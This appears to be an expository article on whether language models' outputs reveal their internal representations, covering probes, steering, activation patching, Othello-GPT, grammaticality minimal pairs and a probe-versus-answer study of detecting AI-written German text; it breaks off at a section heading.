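# Whether a language model's answers reveal what it represents or believes

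## What a model's answers could show about its internal states

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. People often take its answers as evidence of what it represents internally. For example, if a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, it presumably represents some grammar, and if it can draw a usable street plan, it presumably has some kind of map. Psychologists make the same kind of inference about people, mostly without being able to check it by looking inside. Researchers with access to a language model's network can read every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and let the computation continue. They can therefore check the inference case by case, and it does not always hold.

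### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The prompt is first cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding step turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates that vector. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes how this works in a small model. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a small feed-forward network transforms the result, and both add their output to the vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores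 into probabilities.

A sampling rule picks one token from the model's probability distribution, the program appends it to the prompt, and the calculation runs again for the next token. The user sees only the resulting text, which leaves out much of what the model computed, including the probability it gave each token. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 51 per cent can print the same word as one that gave it 99 per cent.

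A base model, which has had only this next-token training, continues text. Given an exam question, it may well produce a second exam question. Developers train it further so that it replies as an assistant. This post-training changes the network's weights, so it can alter both the hidden states and the step from hidden states to words. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the post-training of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, as typically combining supervised training on worked examples with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. A post-trained model's answer can thus reflect what the network encodes about the subject, what it has learned about how an assistant should sound, or both. For example, a model may say "I have no opinion on that" only because it was trained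 to reply that way.

### Three claims that one answer can suggest

Suppose a model correctly answers which of two rivers is longer. The weakest conclusion is that a trained classifier could decode information about river length from the model's hidden states. A stronger one is that the answer depends on that information, so changing the information would change the answer. The strongest is that the model believes that river is longer, meaning that some internal state tracks whether this is true and guides what the model says and does across different tasks.

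To show that information can be decoded from a model's hidden states, researchers need a classifier that succeeds on examples it did not train on and beats controls that rule out simpler explanations. To show that the model's output depends on that information, they have to intervene on the hidden states after predicting how the output should change. To show that the model believes something, they would have to find that it uses the same state when the question is reworded, when the task changes, and when it has to act on the fact instead of stating it. Philosophers dispute whether language models have any such states.

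Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a more exact account of what lies between bare decodability and belief. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if four conditions hold (Yetman takes them to be jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary):

- R carries information about z. In the technical sense, the mutual information I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R) is above zero, where H is entropy, the average surprise in observing a variable. Observing R makes z less surprising.
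- S can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the inks the printer had in stock. A driver uses only the information about the streets, so for the driver the map represents only the streets. If carrying information were enough for representation, the map would also represent the inks, and many other things would count as represented too, since almost everything correlates with something. So even strong evidence that information can be decoded from a model's internal states shows only that the states carry it. Yetman does not extend the account to belief, for which other philosophers add requirements such as accuracy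 and coherence.

### Good answers without the ability, bad answers with it

Linguists since Chomsky have distinguished competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf define the two in terms that do not presuppose a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers studying language models guard almost exclusively against wrongly crediting a model with an ability because it answered well, and seldom against wrongly denying it an ability because it answered badly.

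Yetman illustrates the first mistake with an example. Maha is driving home when her partner phones and asks her to collect the children from a school she has never driven to from her usual route. She brings them home. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or followed a habit, such as taking every right turn, that happened to lead to the school. Her success doesn't show which method she used. Yetman compares this to BERT, an older language model that McCoy and colleagues tested on whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied partly on word overlap, judging that the second sentence followed if it was made up of words from the first. This shortcut worked on common test sets but failed on sentences chosen to break it.

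A system can answer any finite set of questions correctly by reasoning or, in the limiting case, by looking up each answer in a stored table. Its outputs on those questions are the same either way. Success on inputs unlike anything in training is strong evidence against a plain look-up table, because the table has no entries for new questions. But a rule of thumb also gives correct answers to new questions within a certain range, and more testing of the same kind may never go outside that range.

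The second mistake can occur when a test demands some skill besides the one it is meant to measure, or when it allows too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf give an example of too little computation using Huginn-0125, an experimental model that refines its hidden state a variable number of times before it answers. In the test sentence, someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of refinement, the model gives "jars" the higher probability, but after more rounds it favours "glow sticks". The weights and the sentence stay the same, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that the model lacked the common sense it shows in later rounds. Memorised answers can also interfere. In small transformers trained on modular addition, they can still cause errors on new sums after the model has learned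 a general method.

This defence can be misused, because one can always claim that a failing model has the ability but something got in the way. It is justified in the Huginn case because the obstacle is identified and removing it leads to the right answer. Without such a demonstration, a bad answer is still some evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Four ways to check

The simplest check, direct measurement, uses the model's output without asking it to judge, explain or choose between numbered options. A researcher feeds the model two texts and compares the log probabilities it assigns to them. Each text's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This comparison doesn't reveal the mechanism behind the probabilities. The totals also depend on things like sentence length and rare words, so the two texts have to match closely.

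*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual procedure for training a linear probe on a model's internal states. Researchers collect inputs with known labels, run them through the model, record the hidden states at one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those states. If the classifier does well on new examples, the states carry information about the labelled property. But because the probe learns from labels, a capable one can find patterns that depend little on what the model has learned. One control, from Hewitt and Liang, trains the same probe on shuffled labels, where only memorisation can help. They call the gap between the real and shuffled scores selectivity, and a small gap means that much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own learning. Researchers also compare the results with those from an untrained network with random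 weights.

Another control trains a classifier on the text alone, without the network's hidden states. *How High Is 0.6?*, a single-author preprint by Garg (2026), uses this idea to rescale probe scores. The floor F is the score that simple features of the input achieve, and the ceiling C is the best score that the full input allows. A probe's raw score R becomes (R − F) / (C − F), the share of the possible improvement over the floor that the probe achieves. The correction can be drastic, as with the probes that Chen and colleagues trained to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat. Those probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, but a classifier that saw only short sequences from the conversations reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal those attributes, so, as Garg notes, the probe scores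 neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

Even a probe that passes every control may have found information that the model doesn't use. Hidden states are computed from the input and retain much of its information, including details that no later layer uses. A probe is trained to detect a chosen property, and the procedure doesn't test whether the rest of the network responds to that property. Millière cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed particular information, such as parts of speech, from a model's hidden states and measured how much its predictions suffered. Removing information that was easy to decode did not reliably have a large effect on the predictions.

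In steering, a researcher intervenes on a model's hidden state x by adding a vector v, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength, and observes whether the output changes in the predicted direction. Yetman describes a related experiment in which Templeton and colleagues set an internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet associated with brain science to a high value. When asked for the most interesting science, the model then changed its answer from physics to neuroscience.

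Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then copy a single hidden state from the first run into the second. If the second run now ends in "Paris", the copied state carried the information that decided the answer. Repeating the swap at each layer and token shows where that information is located. Because the copied state comes from the model's own processing, the researcher doesn't first have to find a direction that represents the city. But the state also carries over everything else it encodes, so the two prompts should differ in only one respect.

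If either kind of intervention leaves the output unchanged, the result is hard to interpret. Networks contain a lot of redundancy, and Yetman points out that if an answer has two sufficient causes, removing one won't change it. A change in the output can also mislead, because the same hidden state may encode several properties at once. One safeguard, which Yetman takes from Harding, is to check that probes for other properties give the same readings after the edit as before.

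### A worked example: Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game played on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must place a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves doesn't record those changes. To tell from the list which moves are legal, one has to work out the state of the board or find some substitute for it.

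In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or a board. On games outside its training set, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent for the same network before training. To test for memorisation, they trained it again without any game that opened on the square C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02 per cent. These results rule out memorised games as the explanation, but they do not establish that the network represents the board, since it could have learned many regularities about which moves tend to follow which.

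So Li and colleagues trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. A two-layer, nonlinear probe erred on 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states the obvious worry: <br>

a probe of that power might have worked out the board by itself, from traces of the moves. The random-weights control goes some way to meeting the objection in *Agentic Large Language Models*, because the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25 per cent.

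Li and colleagues also edited the network's hidden states during a game. They adjusted the states at the latest move, from the middle of the network onward, until the probe's reading of one square changed. They then compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. I don't see how stored continuations could explain this second result, since such boards cannot occur in training.

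A linear probe's error rate had never fallen below 20 per cent, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda and colleagues found that the black and white labels had caused the poor result. When they instead labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, against about 75 per cent for black and white. Adding a single vector at each layer flipped a disc in the network's representation as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate edits, with 0.10 errors on average. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that information is absent. Garg compared the probes with a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores all later flips. In black and white, this classifier gets 80 per cent of squares right, above the linear probe's 74. With the relative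 labels, the same features give 81 per cent and the probe 99, a gap that disc placement cannot explain.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its internal board and then derives the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the moves in late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler cues.

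Training data also matter. When Li and colleagues trained a version on human championship games, its top move was legal about 95 per cent of the time, and a nonlinear probe recovered its board with roughly 9 per cent error. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a championship-trained model predicts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same position. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. A model can therefore make mostly legal moves and have a decodable board without representing the board consistently.

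The evidence is stronger for the version trained on random games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. In Othello-GPT, the board is decodable and the moves depend on it. Nanda and colleagues describe changing the model's "belief state", but the network only predicts moves. Nobody can ask it what colour a square is, or compare its reply with a decision it makes elsewhere, so the tests that would separate a belief from a representation cannot be run. An assistant model can answer such questions, but its answer is another output, which may or may not draw on the state in question.

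## Judging which sentence is grammatical

Grammar is convenient for checking a model's answers because a language model assigns a probability to every sentence, whether or not anyone asks it a question. Linguists test these probabilities with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one small feature that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet", so a model that relied on neighbouring words would favour "is".

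This example applies direct measurement to the pair, using invented numbers. The first five words are the same in both sentences and contribute −18.0 to each sentence's total log probability. Suppose the model then gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" a probability of 0.06. Their natural logarithms are −1.2 and −2.8. "On the table" adds −4.0 after "are" and −4.2 after "is". The totals are −23.2 for the grammatical sentence and −25.0 for the ungrammatical one. The model passes because it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, about six times as high (e^1.8 ≈ 6).

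The other method is to show the model both sentences, numbered, and ask which is better English. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the grammatical sentence comes first and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.55 and "2" a probability of 0.37. With the order swapped, it gives "1" 0.48 and "2" 0.44. It picks "1" both times, so it scores one out of two, the same as guessing, though its sentence probabilities haven't changed. Unlike the direct comparison, this method requires the model to interpret the question, compare two sentences it has already read, connect the better one to a numeral and output that numeral.

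### The first systematic comparison

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested how far the two methods agree. They use the term "metalinguistic judgment" for an answer to a question about a piece of language. They tested three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

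In the first of four tasks, word prediction, the model had to supply the last word of sentences such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings". In word comparison, it chose the more plausible of two endings, such as whether an archer released an "arrow" or an "interview". The other two tasks used 735 minimal pairs covering many points of English syntax. In one, the model had to say whether a single sentence was a good sentence of English, and in the other it saw both sentences of a pair and chose the better one.

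Hu and Levy wrote three kinds of prompt for each task. A simple question kept the sentence close to the point where the model had to answer. An instruction addressed the model as "a helpful writing assistant". A more complex question put the most text between the sentence and the answer. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The few exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words best when given the instruction. Hu and Levy also measured how strongly each method favoured the right answer on each item. The results from prompting correlated less with the direct ones as the prompt became less like direct measurement and the task became less like next-word prediction.

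Word prediction gives the clearest evidence of a mismatch between models' answers and their probabilities. A model's next-word probabilities are its predictions, so a model that answered "What word is most likely to come next?" perfectly would give the same probabilities with the question as without it. The models tested gave different ones. For syntax, the probabilities aren't guaranteed to be the right reference, so the argument depends on the higher accuracy of direct measurement. Every model that scored above chance was also more accurate when shown both sentences at once than when asked about one.

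Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer about which sentence is grammatical cannot show that a model lacks the grammatical generalisation. They suggest treating the probabilities of sentences as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for language models. He argued that a person who misreads a sentence may recover with more time, but a model computes the same distribution however long one waits, so its failures are failures of competence. This is true of one fixed prompt, but a network can rank two sentences correctly by probability and still fail to use that ranking when a different prompt asks for a numeral.

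The evidence is limited because the models are old and mostly small, and Hu and Levy gave them no worked examples in the prompt, which might have helped. Repeating the comparison also requires access to token probabilities. Two days before the paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped providing them for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Task demands and smaller models

Developmental psychologists face the same problem with children. Babies of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, long before they can say the names. A test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such difficulties, which are unrelated to the ability being tested, "task demands".

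Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether these demands hurt weaker models more. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. For word prediction and grammaticality, they compared direct measurement with the judgments models gave when asked. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared choosing between given answers with producing an answer. In one reasoning test, models had to continue patterns of digits. The other used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat.

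The more demanding method generally gave lower scores in all four domains, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. The link with size was statistically significant for digit patterns, word prediction and grammaticality, though only just for grammaticality (p = 0.046), and not for the puzzles. Among the Pythia models, the gaps stayed roughly the same as size increased. The Pythia and OLMo models scored near chance when Hu and Frank asked them about grammaticality, so size made little difference to those scores. During OLMo 7B's training, its directly measured word predictions stopped improving early, but its answers kept improving when the same task was posed as a question.

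The two reasoning tests are weaker evidence than the language tests, because a model with no reasoning ability would also show a gap. By guessing, it would be right half the time when choosing between two answers but almost never when it had to produce one. For grammaticality, chance is 50 per cent under both methods, so guessing can't explain the gap.

### Should models and people take the same test?

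Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three language models for grammaticality judgments and reported "low language accuracy, absence of response stability, and a yes-response bias". In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) built minimal pairs from the same materials and compared the log probabilities the models gave the two sentences in each pair. By this measure, the models agreed with people much better.

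Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that this judges people and models by different standards. The people in the original study had to answer a question. If researchers score people by their answers but models by their probabilities, the comparison unfairly favors the models.

Linguists' evidence consists largely of speakers' judgments, and a speaker can reject a sentence without seeing a corrected version. The probability a model assigns to a sentence can't be used in the same way. It also depends on the sentence's length and on how rare its words are, so no single cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Comparing the two sentences of a minimal pair avoids this problem only because a researcher has already supplied the right alternative.

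The same question can be harder for one test-taker than for another. Adults easily understand "Is this a good sentence?", but a small base model may hardly respond to it as a question at all. Millière and Rathkopf call the failure to allow for such obstacles "auxiliary oversight", a kind of anthropocentric bias in evaluating language models. There is evidence of this kind of obstacle in grammaticality judgments, since the same model often assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair but chooses the wrong one when asked.

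The right test therefore depends on the claim. Someone who wants to use a model as a proofreader should ask it for judgments. Dentella and colleagues' results are good evidence that the three models they tested were poor at judging grammaticality, but weak evidence that the models had not learned the grammar.

### The inarticulate gap in 101 languages

Most of this work concerned English. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended it to 101 languages and much newer models. They used MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 minimal pairs that test agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. Their "inarticulate gap" is a post-trained model's accuracy by direct measurement minus its accuracy when asked which of two sentences is correct.

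Base models also have the gap, so it doesn't originate in post-training. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the gap for base Gemma 3 models shrinks from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the 1-billion-parameter base model was right at most 53 per cent of the time when asked. The post-trained versions have smaller gaps at both sizes, 0.228 and 0.038.

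It would be natural to conclude that post-training helps a model to express what it has learned. For the 27-billion-parameter model, this is mostly wrong. In the same seven languages, its direct accuracy fell from 98.6 to 95.2 per cent with post-training. Subtracting the gaps from these figures gives an asked accuracy of about 91.6 per cent before and 91.3 after. The answers did not improve, and the gap closed because the direct score came down. The averages over all 101 languages vary a good deal between models:

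| Model | Direct, base (%) | Asked, base (%) | Direct, post-trained (%) | Asked, post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 77.3 | 49.6 | 68.0 | 54.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2 | 70.2 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |

After post-training, Gemma 4 31B does better when asked, the reverse of the usual result. Qwen 3 8B's direct score rises after post-training, but its answers drop to chance. Chen and Jumelet switched off the reasoning mode of every model that has one, so these figures don't show how well such a model would answer after working through the question. Size clearly isn't the only factor, but the developers have not published enough about their post-training to identify the cause of the difference.

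Chen and Jumelet call the fall in direct accuracy an "alignment tax". In Gemma 4 31B, post-training turned 14.5 per cent of all pairs from right to wrong and only 2.9 per cent from wrong to right. After post-training, for example, the model gives "remains" a higher probability than "remain" in "Many details remain to be worked out". The base model had tended to favour the correct sentence less strongly in the pairs that went from right to wrong. Part of the fall may come from the measurement, because Chen and Jumelet scored base models on the bare sentences and post-trained models on the same sentences inside a chat format. Post-training can also reverse a judgment altogether, as the next section shows for a different task.

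A small gap can also mean that the model has little knowledge to express. In the 36 languages with the least web text, the base Gemma 3 27B model averages only 67 per cent by direct measurement, where guessing would give 50. In these languages, the gap for the post-trained Gemma 3 models is small at all four sizes, between 0.035 and 0.062, and doesn't shrink steadily as the models grow. Some of the languages have fewer than 20 test pairs. MultiBLiMP also covers only agreement, so the results provide little evidence about the rest of grammar.

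### Wording and answer format

When a model is asked for a judgment, its answer also depends on how it is asked. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for antonyms of the same words using different prompts. Some prompts described the task in various wordings, and others gave example word pairs. Accuracy varied by up to a factor of four, so the model could evidently produce many antonyms that it missed under the worse prompts.

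Yang and colleagues traced part of this variation to particular attention heads in the instruction-tuned version of the model. When they converted the output of these heads into vocabulary words, the words described the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse", rather than giving its answer. On average, 73 per cent of the heads they found for a task were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Prompts that led to correct answers activated the heads more strongly. They then took the heads' average activations from successful prompts, scaled them up and patched them into failed ones, which repaired some of the failures. In those cases the network could retrieve the answer, but the prompt had produced too weak a signal about what to retrieve.

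This explanation is partial. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 per cent of performance across 17 simple tasks, and the method finds only tasks that the network encodes in recognisable words. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains failed grammaticality judgments, although it plausibly could.

The vocabulary of a problem matters too, even when its logic stays the same. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, wrote 500 family puzzles in two versions. In one, Julia and Ben are siblings, Ben is a parent of Eric, and the model has to say how Julia is related to Eric. The other version replaces the relations with invented words and defines them: "wug" means that two people are siblings, and "nuk" that one is a parent of the other. The correct answer is "aunt" in both. When they answered without visible reasoning, all four models did better with the familiar words:

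| Model | Familiar words (%) | Invented words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 |

The Qwen3.8-27B figures depend partly on how answers were scored. Only 253 of its 500 answers to the invented-word puzzles used a kinship term on the accepted list. Among its answers that used a listed term, 82.0 per cent were correct with familiar words and 57.3 per cent with invented ones, though these percentages cover different sets of puzzles. The other three models nearly always used a listed term, so unlisted terms can't explain the gaps between their scores with familiar and invented words.

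Pashby then changed only the form of the answer, using a harder set of puzzles with irrelevant facts added. When Gemma 4 31B could answer in any words, it solved 92.0 per cent of the familiar puzzles and 56.4 per cent of the invented ones. When the prompt listed the 15 possible kinship terms, the figures rose to 95.6 and 91.6 per cent. The list narrowed the options but gave no information about the family. Guessing among 15 terms would be right only about 7 per cent of the time, so it cannot account for the 35-point rise on the invented puzzles. The same list reversed the gap for Qwen3.8-27B, which then did better with the invented words.

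In another condition, each kinship term had a letter, and the model had to answer with that letter. Although this adds a step, Gemma 4 31B's scores rose further, to 99.4 and 99.0 per cent. The demands of a task therefore depend on more than the number of steps it seems to involve, and researchers have to find out by experiment which format a model handles well. When Pashby let the models reason for up to 512 tokens before answering the original puzzles, Gemma 4 31B solved over 99 per cent of both versions. Extra computation helped here, contrary to Katzir's argument, although allowing only 32 tokens lowered all four models' scores on invented words.

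### Direct measurement is not a gold standard

Although a model's answers are unreliable evidence of what it has learned, sentence probability should not be treated as the true measure either. In Hu and Levy's preliminary test of one GPT-3.5 model in Mandarin, asking the model which of two sentences was better gave an accuracy of 0.8, while comparing the sentences' probabilities directly gave only 0.6. They suggest that a Chinese sentence with no context may have been a poor input for a model built mainly for English.

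Chen and Jumelet's results fit that explanation. They put a short statement in the same language before each sentence, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"), and again compared the probabilities of the two sentences. This raised the base models' accuracy from 81.9 to 84.0 per cent, averaged over the largest model in each of six families. The gains were largest in languages with little web text. Without the added statement, the probabilities had understated how well those models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

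Ide, Nishida and colleagues found in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (NAACL 2025) that some prompted methods beat raw sentence probability in English and Chinese. In one method, researchers ask the model whether each of two sentences is acceptable and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes". Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.90 for the grammatical sentence and 0.75 for the ungrammatical one (invented numbers again). It answers "yes" to both, so a test based only on its answers marks one right and one wrong. Comparing the two probabilities gives the right result, because a general bias towards "yes" affects both sentences. So some of the apparent weakness of prompted judgments comes from how researchers score them.

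Linear probes of a model's hidden states can score even higher. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes probes trained on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences in English, Chinese and German. On syntax, the probes scored about 97 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for asking the models for judgments. Direct measurement scored in between. The paper argues that the probes could serve as the ground truth for competence.

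That claim goes too far. A probe learns from labelled examples which differences count as grammatical, while the other two methods involve no such training. He et al. adjusted for what a probe can learn when each sentence is assigned a random vector. But those vectors contain no information about the sentence's words, so the control can't show how well a classifier would do from the text alone. As with any probe, the result also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it predicts words.

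Probe scores were nearly the same for the base and chat versions of these models, but the chat versions answered questions about grammatical form better. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how these models use information to answer more than it changed the information a probe can recover. This may also explain why Chen and Jumelet's models lost direct accuracy, but nobody has yet run the probes on those models.

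## Judging who wrote a text and whether a negated statement is true

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares probes with models' answers before and after post-training, but for a different kind of judgment. The main question was whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Each text has a known author, so Laubrock could score probes and answers against the same facts. The study used six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions: Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B.

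The texts came from three corpora. The first has 300 chat messages, 61 by students on a lab course and 239 by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were prompted to write a message to a private group chat. The students' messages were unpublished, so no model can have memorised them. Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words because the AI and human messages differed in length. The second corpus has 103 segments from 14 newspaper articles, some by a local journalist and some by GPT-5.4. The third pairs 119 human summaries of textbook chapters with summaries by ChatGPT.

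Laubrock gave the model a text and asked for one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). The score for each text was the log probability of "KI" minus that of "Mensch", so a score above zero means the model gave "KI" the higher probability. The order of the two options affects the answer, so Laubrock averaged each score over both orders.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A judge who misses most AI texts may be unable to tell them from human ones, or may be able to but seldom willing to say "AI". Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering to study perception, measures these two things separately. Let H be the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI (the hit rate) and F the share of human texts that it calls AI (the false-alarm rate). The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, and the criterion,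 c, are then:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Guessing gives a d′ of zero. In this task, a positive c means a bias towards "human". Suppose a judge labels 30 per cent of the AI texts and 10 per cent of the human texts as AI. Then d′ is −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76, and c is 0.90. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the judge would correctly label about 65 per cent of the AI texts, but would also mislabel about 35 per cent of the human texts.

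These formulas use yes-or-no answers. For graded scores, there is a measure called AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. If both sets of scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means d′ apart, the difference between two such scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. It is above zero with probability Φ(d′/√2), which gives the formula Laubrock used:

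d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

The median probe had a d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages. Dividing by √2 gives 0.95, and Φ(0.95) is about 0.83, so the probe scored the AI text higher than the human text in about 83 of every 100 pairs. The lowest d′ for a model's own answers was −1.30, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.18, so that model gave more weight to the answer "AI" for the human text than for the AI text in about 82 of every 100 pairs.

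A bias towards answering "human" can't produce a negative d′. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three AI texts score −2.0, −1.5 and −1.0 and three human texts score −1.2, −0.8 and −0.4. All six scores are below zero, so the model answers "human" every time. Adding 3 to each score reverses the bias, and the model answers "AI" every time. The AI text still has the higher score in only one of the nine possible pairs (−1.0 against −1.2 before the shift), so the AUC stays at 0.11. It can rise above one half only if the order of the scores changes.

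### Good probes, poor answers

Laubrock trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way up each network. Texts derived from the same human original never appeared in both the training and the test data. The median d′ was 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the news and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. With shuffled labels, the probes performed at chance.

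The models' own answers were far worse. This table gives their d′ before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt:

| Model | Chats | News | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
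| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |

The figure of −1.30 comes from the post-trained Qwen3 on the news texts, with its own chat format. The reversal is in the scores behind the answers. Someone using these models would not have seen mostly reversed verdicts, because in 23 of the 36 conditions in the table the model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts.

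Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average fall across the six families was 0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A fall of that size would lower the AUC of a judge starting at chance from 0.50 to about 0.41. The fall was very small in OLMo 2 (0.10) and OLMo 3 (0.06). It averaged 0.42 on the news, 0.41 on the textbook summaries and 0.19 on the chats, but only the news result was statistically reliable. The last OLMo 3 figure in the table is also doubtful, because the model put only about 30 per cent of its probability on the two answer words.

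The wording of the prompt mattered almost as much as post-training. Laubrock repeated the comparison with a paraphrased prompt and with the question placed before the text. The average fall over the three prompts was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 model-and-corpus combinations showed a fall with all three. The fall therefore holds on average, and a particular model may well show a rise.

For three of the families, the developers had also released versions from intermediate stages of post-training. Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. On the textbook summaries, Apertus went from +0.43 to −0.04 during this stage and stayed there through the later ones.

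### What the answers followed

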